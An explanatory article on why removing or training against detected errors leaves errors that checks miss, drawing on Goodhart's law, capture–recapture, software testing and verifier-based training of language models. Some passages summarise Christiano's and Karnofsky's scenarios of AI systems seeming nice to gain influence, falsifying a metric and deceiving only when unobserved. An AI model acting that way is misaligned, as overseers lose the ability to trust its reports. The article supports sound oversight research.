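# How removing or penalising detected errors selects for errors that are hard to detect

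## Errors, checks and what happens to a caught mistake

People who build and use AI systems look for mistakes by reading answers, running tests on programs, or having a second model grade results. They then discard the mistakes they catch or train the system to stop making them. Either response usually reduces the number of mistakes, but the errors that remain are disproportionately ones the check misses. This happens because most checks find some kinds of error more easily than others, and the clean-up reaches only what the check has found. A spell checker has the same effect on an essay. It marks "recieve", which isn't in its dictionary, but passes over "their" where the writer meant "there". Once the writer has corrected everything it marks, the essay has fewer errors, and most of those left are real words in the wrong place.

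Errors in American student essays seem to have shifted from misspellings to wrong words, which are harder for spell checkers to detect. According to Macmillan's *The Top Twenty*, a guide for college writers, spelling errors were once the most common kind by more than three to one, but wrong words now lead by a wide margin. *20 Most Common Writing Errors* (2016), from the college writing site Excelsior OWL, puts spelling at only 5% of student errors by 2006. The surveys behind these figures were done about twenty years apart, and other things may have changed in that time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the shift spell checkers caused. Spell checkers' own suggestions may also have produced some of the wrong words, according to Macmillan. A student who types "definately" and accepts the suggestion "defiantly" has replaced an error that the software can mark with one that it cannot.

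### Terms

A check is any person, test, rule or model that judges whether an output is right and then accepts or rejects it. If a check produces a score, someone has to choose the score at which an output is accepted. A missed error is a wrong output that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects.

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different fields. Verifiers are programs or models that judge answers, for example to mathematical or coding problems. Papers on them treat "this answer is correct" as the positive result, so they call a missed error a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative". In medical testing and security monitoring, a positive result means a problem was found, so a "false positive" is a false alarm.

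A check has two pass rates, the share of correct outputs it accepts and the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A fair description needs both, since a reviewer who accepts everything has a perfect pass rate for correct outputs. A reviewer who accepts 90 of 100 correct proofs and 20 of 100 wrong ones has pass rates of 90% and 20%, and so raises ten false alarms and misses twenty errors.

The detectability of an error is the probability that a given check catches it. The pass rate for wrong outputs is one minus their average detectability, but the average doesn't show how detectability varies between errors. Each of the 100 wrong proofs might have had the same four-in-five chance of rejection, in which case the 20 survivors are a random sample of all the wrong proofs. Or 80 might have contained an algebra slip, which this reviewer always spots, and 20 might have relied on a theorem that does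 not apply, which this reviewer never spots. In that case, every survivor misuses a theorem. The claim that surviving errors are harder to detect therefore holds only when a check catches some errors more often than others.

Detectability also depends on the check. A spell checker will almost never catch "their" written for "there", but an attentive reader nearly always will. "Hard to detect" always means "hard for a particular check to detect", so an error that one check misses may be obvious to another.

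### How a language model answers, and how training changes it

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers, each with its own probability. One wrong answer may have a chance of one in three and another a chance of one in a million. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Generating an answer does not change the parameters.

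Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters by trial and error. The model, usually called the policy in this setting, produces answers to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and answers with below-average rewards less probable, and the process repeats with the adjusted model. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that this kind of training gives developers a system that is good at the task while nobody really knows how or why. Because the algorithm relies on the score, two answers with the same score are reinforced equally, even if one of them is wrong. And since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, any probability a penalised answer loses goes to other answers, right or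 wrong.

For many tasks no automatic score exists. Tests can check a program, but not whether a summary is faithful or an explanation clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, or say which of two they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the original model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its reward, because the process needs far more scores than people could give by hand. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop RLHF, described a scheme of this kind in a passage that Carl Shulman quotes in a comment on Christiano's later post *What failure looks like* (2019). In that passage, Christiano cautions that a world which looks appealing on a screen is not the same as a good world, and that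 the gap between the two is already large.

Errors can get through either of the two layers of checking in RLHF. People may rate a wrong answer highly because it persuades them, and the reward model may give a high score to an answer that people would have marked down if they had seen it. The experimental evidence on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people is disputed.

### Filtering, resampling and training on verdicts

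There are three ways to respond when a check rejects an output. Filtering discards the rejected output and uses the rest, as when a company screens its chatbot's replies and blocks the ones that fail. Resampling discards the rejected output and draws others from the same model until one passes, as when a programmer has a model write a function repeatedly until a version passes the tests. Training on verdicts uses the check's results to update the model's parameters, so that outputs the check accepts become more likely. RLHF is an example, with the reward model as the check.

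Filtering and resampling leave the model unchanged, so a given error is as likely on the thousandth draw as on the first. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 draws a model makes a particular error that the check misses. A filter lets those 2 through, and they make up a larger share of the remaining errors only because the filter has removed others. Resampling keeps the same odds on each draw but makes more draws, which gives the missed error more chances to appear.

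Training a model on a checker's verdicts changes how often it makes each kind of error. An error the checker misses earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training can make it more frequent than it was before checking, for example from 2 in 100 to 20 in 100. Something similar happens when a student accepts a spellchecker's suggestion of "defiantly" for a misspelled "definitely", because the check has helped produce an error that it cannot detect.

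Some practices that look like filtering count as training. A developer who discards rejected outputs and trains the next model on the accepted ones is indirectly training on the verdicts. Building several versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest caught mistakes has much the same effect, because the choice favours versions whose mistakes the test does not find, even though no single version has changed. Christiano similarly says in *What failure looks like* that his concern applies whether an algorithm adjusts the parameters or engineers change the design by hand.

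### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version of the idea comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had until then shown the most stable relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its most quoted form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart also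 makes a point that the popular version omits: the authority that sets a target has an interest in seeing it met, and may hold back when it notices manipulation so that it can claim a success. People who check for errors can likewise have their own reasons to accept flawed results.

Goodhart was describing a statistical relation that weakens, and applying his idea to errors that survive a check takes a further step. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) supplies most of that step. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so filters states by admitting those in which M reaches some threshold c. In the simplest case, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M tends to select for both a high G and high noise. For example, if G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread,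 a state with an M of 4 has, on average, a G of 2 and noise of 2.

The filter still helps in this model, since the outputs above the threshold are better on average than the outputs as a whole. But their scores overstate their quality, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional and consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. They list three other effects: scores can become so extreme that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, the regulator's intervention can break the causal link between the two, and an agent with different aims can exploit the measure. In a footnote, they also mention selection in which the chosen states shape the next generation, as in evolution. Training on verdicts is close to this.

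Software testers made a similar point long before. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual", and called this the pesticide paradox. The name suits training better than testing, because insects that survive a spray breed and can pass on their resistance, whereas a bug that survives a test just stays in the code.

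Christiano's 2019 post applied this kind of worry to machine learning across a whole society. Its first half contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure, such as persuading someone and helping them work out what is true, or reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Trial and error works on the measurable goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can try enormous numbers of strategies. He imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. The argument in this half doesn't depend on any machine intending to mislead people.

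The second half does involve systems with something like aims of their own, which Christiano calls influence-seeking. He argues that if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence, and a careless test for niceness can make matters worse. He says he does not know how often training would come across such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He also sees some hope, because training modifies successful policies a little at a time and might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to score well.

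Karnofsky's essay describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems give wrong answers, or write software to falsify a metric, such as a website's loading time, instead of making the site faster. The developers modify the training and afterwards notice fewer incidents. The systems may have become less deceptive, or they may have become better at deceiving or at working out when they would be caught, so that they deceive only when they can get away with it. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his competitors failed to hide their doping. An investigation established Armstrong's own doping more than five years after his last win.

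A simpler explanation, which requires no skill at deception, is that the training removed only the incidents that the developers could see. The number of noticed incidents falls in every one of these cases, so developers need a measure that played no part in the training to distinguish between them. Cold Takes mentions two lines of research that might help, one on models' internal workings and the other on forms of supervision that include randomised audits.

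By 2026, people were using this claim as a premise in arguments about handing research over to AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect that training AI research agents for human approval will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even when no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

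## What filtering removes and what it leaves

If a check catches a given type of error with probability d, about N(1 − d) of N such errors survive one pass. If repeated verdicts on the same error are independent, about N(1 − d)^n survive n passes. The ratio of hard-to-detect errors to easily detected ones therefore grows with every pass. An error that the check catches 95% of the time has a 0.25% chance of surviving two passes, while one that it catches 10% of the time has an 81% chance.

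### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, 200 contain easy errors and 100 contain hard errors. A check catches 95% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and raises no false alarms. One pass removes 190 answers with easy errors and 10 with hard errors. That leaves 800 answers, 100 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. But hard errors rise from a third of all errors to nine-tenths, and the average chance that the check catches an error falls from 67% to 18.5%.

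People who use the answers are better off after the first pass. The next checker has a harder job, though. The first pass caught two-thirds of the errors, but a second would catch only 18 or 19 of the remaining 100. Removing nine-tenths of the hard errors would take 22 independent passes, whereas a single pass removes more than nine-tenths of the easy ones.

Let m be the average detectability before the pass, and v the variance of detectability, which measures how much it differs between errors. For any mix of errors, the average among the survivors is m − v/(1 − m). In the example, m is 0.667 and v is 0.161, so the survivors' average is 0.185. If all errors are equally detectable, v is zero and the average stays the same.

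Because 1 − m is in the denominator, a little variation matters most for a check that catches nearly everything. A check that catches 99% of 990 errors and none of ten others leaves about 20 errors. Half of those are of the kind it never catches, which made up only 1% of the errors at the start.

### Repeating the same check

The formula for n passes assumes that each pass has an independent chance of catching the error. That may be roughly true of a proofreader who misses things through tiredness, but a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same result every time. Zhang (2026) makes this point in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* about the tests that developers use to train models that write code. The mistakes these tests make do not average out as random noise would, because a wrong program that passes once will pass on every later attempt. Each wrong program therefore has a detectability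 of either 0 or 1, and one pass removes everything the tests can remove.

Language models that act as judges fall somewhere in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote amplifies the view most judges already hold, and most judges accepted many of these wrong answers.

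More judge calls make an accepted answer less likely to be right when they multiply the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500 the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right ones, and nine calls made results worse on 61% of the problems, although the average over all problems hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. When the model had 64 attempts at each question, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions it answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Repetition therefore helps where judges disagree about wrong answers and does little where they make the same mistake. Requiring all the judges to accept, rather than a majority, would remove more wrong answers but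 also reject more right ones.

### Replacing what the filter removed

The filter in the worked example leaves 800 answers. Getting 1,000 accepted answers from the same model takes 1,250 draws on average, because the check accepts 80% of draws. Those 1,000 answers contain an average of 125 errors, of which 112.5 are hard. That is more hard errors than the original 1,000 answers contained, even though every answer has passed the check.

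| | Pass rate | Before the check | After one pass | After two passes | Resampled to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 700 | 700 | 700 | 875 |
| Easy errors | 5% | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Hard errors | 90% | 100 | 90 | 81 | 112.5 |
| Error rate | | 30% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 12.5% |

Filtering increases a type of output's share when its pass rate is above average. Its share among accepted outputs equals its original share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by the average pass rate. Hard-to-detect errors pass 90% of the time, against an average of 80%, so their share grows from 10% to 11.25%. The share of right answers grows more, from 70% to 87.5%, so the overall error rate still falls. Training on verdicts repeats this reweighting many times.

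False alarms make this worse by lowering the average pass rate, which makes it easier for hard errors to exceed it. If the check in the example also rejected one right answer in five, the average pass rate would fall to 66% and hard errors would make up 13.6% of accepted answers. Hard errors would also pass more often than right answers.

When rejected outputs can't be resampled, false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a check. Iyengar reports an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported bugs in real software. With a single attempt per bug, an agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model judged each fix and discarded those it rated more likely wrong than right, the share fell to 25.1%, because the judge discarded correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

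### The ceiling on resampling

Given enough attempts, a model that is right only some of the time will usually produce a right answer, but the user has to submit one answer, and the check determines which. Let a be the chance that a single draw is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted. Iyengar proves that, for independent draws, the probability of ending up with a right answer within N draws is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). In the worked example, a is 0.7 and s is 0.8. One draw gives a right answer 70% of the time, two give 84%, three give 86.8%, and no number of draws gives more than 87.5%. Further draws make it more likely that the check accepts an answer, but they do not change the odds that the accepted answer is right.

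Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for models that write code. They had most of the models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval and 50 for each task in MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that come with a few tests each. They used these original tests as the check. To decide whether a program that passed was correct, they ran HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks.

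With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and even then several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

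Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program that passes does damage. They gave a right program a value of 1, set a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and ignored computing time. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, which came from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. For some models, including Code Llama, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference between models.

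This share rises even though resampling leaves the model unchanged, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks drop out after an attempt or two, and the model is usually wrong on most of those that remain.

Stroebl and colleagues set out a simple version of this with numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 87% of easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of hard tasks, which make up the other 42%. The tests accept every right program and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted at the first attempt, 16% are wrong. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 42% at the second attempt. At the third attempt it is 58%. Resampling without limit raises overall accuracy from 56% to 72%, but the tests accept wrong programs for the remaining 28% of tasks.

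Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and had human experts review a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to lucky guesses, in which the final answer is correct but the reasoning is not, so a check of the final answer alone cannot catch them. Two language models that reviewed the accepted solutions put the error rate in the five-to-eight-attempt group at only 24.4% and 12.6%, so a second automatic check would have passed many of the errors that people found.

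The programming results depend on the larger test sets being right. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program failed the larger set, because the tests were at fault. They also note that many tasks do not specify how to handle unusual input such as an empty list, so a program may make a defensible choice and still fail the larger set. Zhang later reviewed 2,821 small-model programs that passed MBPP's tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The missed errors on MBPP are therefore partly real bugs and partly disagreements about the task, so a measured ceiling may be somewhat too low.

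Many of the confirmed errors are ordinary bugs. In one of the ten missed errors that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed the tests were less readable than correct ones, and broke the requested naming rules more often, for example. A style review might therefore catch some of the wrong programs that the tests missed.

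In October 2026 Iyengar reanalysed the programs from the 2024 study and measured how often each model's wrong programs passed the tests. On HumanEval this pass rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking by pass rate almost matched the ranking by ability across 17 models. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the 2024 study reported that wrong programs make up a *smaller* share of the passing programs from stronger models. Both findings can hold, because Iyengar's rate is a share of all wrong programs and the 2024 study's is a share of all passing programs. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 85% of the time, and the tests accept every right program, then at the pass rates Iyengar found, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong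 model's share is lower because it makes far fewer errors, even though each one is about twenty times as likely to pass the tests.

A likely reason is that a capable model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. Another possible reason, which neither study rules out, is that developers had trained the stronger models on similar tasks. For reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail, the effect seems to come from calibration. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed score more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. When Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19. All of this evidence comes from older models, since Iyengar generated no new samples and GPT-4o is the strongest model in the HumanEval comparison.

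Another way to use a scoring check is to submit the highest-scoring answer out of many. The ceiling on accuracy is then the share of right answers at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the share among all acceptable answers. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that picking the top answer by a combined score from several judges was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with the judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a similar limit for methods that use a scoring model to guide the search for a solution. These methods beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few, but fell behind as the number grew.

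### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

We cannot work out how many errors a check missed just by counting those it caught. The best known of several indirect methods is capture–recapture, which comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch some hares, mark them, let them go and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carry marks, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the population. The same reasoning works with two reviewers who read the same material separately. If one finds A errors, the other finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / C.

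In the worked example, two reviewers working independently each find 200 of the 300 errors, 190 easy and 10 hard. They share 181.5 errors, all but one of them easy. The estimated total is therefore 200 × 200 / 181.5, or about 220 errors. The two lists together contain 218.5 different errors, so only about 2 seem to be missing, but 81.5 are. The method measures each reviewer's catch rate on the errors the other reviewer found, which are nearly all easy, so it gives 91% instead of the true 67%.

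If independent passes find the same errors easy, the estimate is the true total multiplied by m²/(m² + v), where m and v are again the mean and variance of detectability, so any variation makes it too low. If reviewers have different strengths, with one concentrating on the algebra and the other on the references, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high. Statisticians have long known about both problems. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection, individual heterogeneity* (2014) describes unequal detectability as a common cause of underestimated animal numbers. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), which covers counts of people such as HIV patients, war dead and victims of modern slavery, warns that assuming equal detectability can bias the total in arbitrary ways.

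No amount of such data settles the question without further assumptions. According to *drpop* (2021), the lists contain no information about members of the population that appear on none of them, so an estimate of the total must assume that the lists do not depend on each other too strongly. The lists would be the same whether there were a thousand errors that no reviewer could notice or none. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests estimating only the part of the population whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. In its simulations, this gave much more accurate estimates than trying to estimate the whole population, even when the goal was to know the size of the whole. With a threshold of 20%, the method would aim to count the 200 easy errors in the worked example but would not estimate the 100 hard ones,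 which matter most after filtering.

Software engineers have tried capture–recapture on this problem. According to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, they introduced it in 1992 to software inspections, in which several people read the same code or document for faults. Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared the available models in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* and found that with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of faults.

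Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in their 1992–2002 review that most evaluations recommend the Mh-JK model, which allows faults to differ in detectability. In its simplest form, it adds the number of faults found to (t − 1)/t times the number that only one inspector noticed, where t is the number of inspectors. With two passes over the worked example it estimates 237 errors, which is better than 220 but still well short of the true total of 300. With four passes it estimates 256, which accounts for only 22 of the 66 errors still unfound.

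If an estimate is usually too low by about the same factor, it should be possible to correct it from experience. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed such a correction because software inspections don't meet the method's assumptions and the estimates come out low. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, reported that a version of it gave significantly better estimates in an experiment with C programs. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to calibrating models from their errors on earlier inspections, and confirmed those limits with data. In the worked example, multiplying the estimate of 220 by 1.36 gives the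 right total, but only for this mix of easy and hard errors. Material that has already been filtered has a different mix and needs a different factor.

Reliability-growth models use the timing of failures instead of the overlap between reviewers. Testers run a program, fix each fault when it causes a failure, and watch how the intervals between failures lengthen. An early model by Jelinski and Moranda assumed that every fault causes failures at the same rate, so each fix improves the program by the same amount. In 1981 the statistician Bev Littlewood replaced this with a model in which the rates differ. Faults with high rates tend to show up first, so early fixes help most and the faults left after long testing are those that rarely cause a failure.

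In Littlewood's model, a fault with failure rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), the continuous counterpart of (1 − d)^n. Rates vary between faults according to a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. After t hours, the expected share of faults still present is (β/(β + t))^α, and their average rate has fallen from α/β to α/(β + t). If α is 1 and β is 100 hours, faults start with an average rate of one failure per 100 hours. After 900 hours of testing, a tenth of them remain, with an average rate of one failure per 1,000 hours. If every fault had started with a rate of one failure per 100 hours, only about one in 8,000 would remain. Assuming equal rates therefore makes a program look nearly free of faults when many remain.

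The limits are much like those of capture–recapture. Testing for 900 hours provides almost no evidence about faults that cause a failure once in a million hours, so the estimate for those depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The forecast also holds only if people use the program much as the testers did and the testers recognise failures. Even a correct forecast is less reassuring for checked answers than for software. A software fault that rarely causes a failure in realistic testing will rarely cause one in use, so the faults that remain do little harm, but a wrong answer that a reviewer is unlikely to notice can do as much harm as an obvious one.

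Seeding avoids the problem of unknown totals by adding a known number of errors. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Someone inserts, say, 100 errors before the review and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 60, they have presumably found about 60% of the natural errors too.

The estimate depends on how hard the inserted errors are to detect. In the worked example, one pass finds 200 of the 300 natural errors. If the seeds are like the easy errors, the check finds 95 of the 100 seeds and the estimate is 211 natural errors, which implies that 11 remain unfound when the true number is 100. If the seeds are like the hard errors, the check finds 10 and the estimate is 2,000. Only seeds that mix easy and hard errors in the natural proportion of two to one give 300, and choosing that mix requires knowing how common hard errors are.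 But seeding can expose a blind spot, which capture–recapture and reliability growth cannot, because the person who planted an error knows it is there even if no reviewer finds it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which used data from the training of OpenAI's ChatGPT, included one test set of bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted into model-written code and another of natural bugs that people rating the model's answers had already pointed out. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, but were not typical of the model's own mistakes. The natural bugs were easier to spot, as expected, since people had already found them. Any collection of caught errors is biased in this way towards errors that are easy to detect. In the worked example, 95% of the caught errors are easy, compared with 10% of those that got through, so a developer who studies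 the caught errors learns very little about the others.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides more demanding sets of flawed answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. For some sets, models introduced flaws into solutions, and human experts then reviewed the results and sometimes improved or rewrote them. Experts also marked where each error was. These marks allow a stricter test, because a judge who rejects a flawed solution may have objected to something that was not wrong. Counting such a rejection as a catch would make the error seem easier to detect than it is.

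Developers can estimate missed errors more directly, without assuming how detectable they are, by examining a random sample of accepted answers with a better check. In the worked example, a careful expert who reviewed 80 of the 800 accepted answers would find about ten errors, give or take three. The human review by Rao and colleagues was an audit of this kind. Developers can also audit the check itself. Zhang cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, which found that the tests accept at least one wrong solution on 25–28.5% of the tasks examined.

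An audit is useful only to the extent that the expert catches errors the filter misses, and it requires a large sample when errors are rare. If one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 80 will probably contain no errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the expert would have to examine about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

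## Training a model on a check's verdicts

When a program can check the answers to a task, developers often train a model on the check's verdicts. A set of tests or an answer key gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each round of training changes which errors the model makes, so errors that the check misses may become rarer, persist or come to dominate. Which happens depends on how often these errors pass the check compared with the other answers the model could give, and on whether the model can learn to produce them reliably.

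### How verdicts become updates

A widely used algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In each step the model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight, and the check gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

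If the check accepts five of eight answers, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each rejected answer −1.29. If one of the five accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same advantage as the other four. If it is the only accepted answer in its group, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a missed error most when the check rejects all the model's other answers to that question. When the check accepts or rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

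### Selection among answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these updates do over many steps. They group the model's possible answers to a question into types, such as different ways of solving it, and follow the probability of each type. When the steps are small, the probabilities follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

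dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the probability of type i, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of all types. Types with above-average fitness spread and the rest decline. Fitness in this setting comes from the check's verdicts.

The comparison with biology holds in two more ways. Growth multiplies the probability a type already has, so a type that starts at zero stays there. And because each group contains only a few answers, the probabilities also shift by chance, depending on which answers the model happens to write, much as the make-up of a small population does.

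To find out whether the model improves, Rad and colleagues merge all the types into right and wrong answers. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their law of motion is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts at that point in training. J is Youden's index, the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7.

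Every other factor in the law is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers decline towards zero. If it is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise in the verdicts reduces J and slows learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a check with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. They conclude that random noise changes how fast the model learns but not where training ends, as long as J stays positive.

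### Experiments with random mistakes

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used a set of tests to check whether each program was right, then flipped some of the verdicts at random before training on them. Each run lasted 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

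The model reached 20.8% accuracy with accurate verdicts, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, and 13.4% with a J of zero, which was hardly better than at the start. With a J of −0.1, its accuracy fell to 0.16%. Accuracy clearly rose with J above zero and fell with J below it, but the runs were too short to show that noisy and accurate verdicts lead to the same final accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the end point.

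Rad and colleagues produced a J of 0.3 in two ways. When the check rejected 70% of right programs and accepted no wrong ones, accuracy reached 16.0%. When it accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no right ones, accuracy reached 14.6%. The law of motion accounts for the difference, because for a model that is right 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Rad and colleagues instead explain the result with their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours checks that never reject a right answer, so it predicts the opposite of what they found.

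Most other experiments also suggest that models can learn from very noisy verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks in this kind of training. In one, by Lv and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of the questions. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped only 30%, which corresponds to a J of 0.4 and should merely have slowed its learning.

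Random noise can also change the end point. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting state, and *Rate or Fate?* itself shows that the probability of a wrong answer then settles at a level that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

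Random rewards (J = 0) carry no information about correctness, yet they raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of the text. Others think details of the algorithm strengthened habits the model already had. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

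### When errors differ in how often they pass

In the theory and these experiments, the chance of a mistaken verdict usually depends only on whether the answer is right. Every wrong answer then has the same chance of passing, so none is harder to detect and training cannot favour such errors. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that the remaining errors become more evenly spread, because the most common wrong answers lose probability fastest.

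In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the verifier's errors don't depend on an answer's content beyond whether it is correct. In their model, the average reward for an answer equals J times its true reward plus a constant. The constant drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group average, so random noise only shrinks the training signal, multiplying it by J. But they warn that an answer's content can affect the verdict in practice, for example when a stock phrase makes a language-model judge more likely to accept it.

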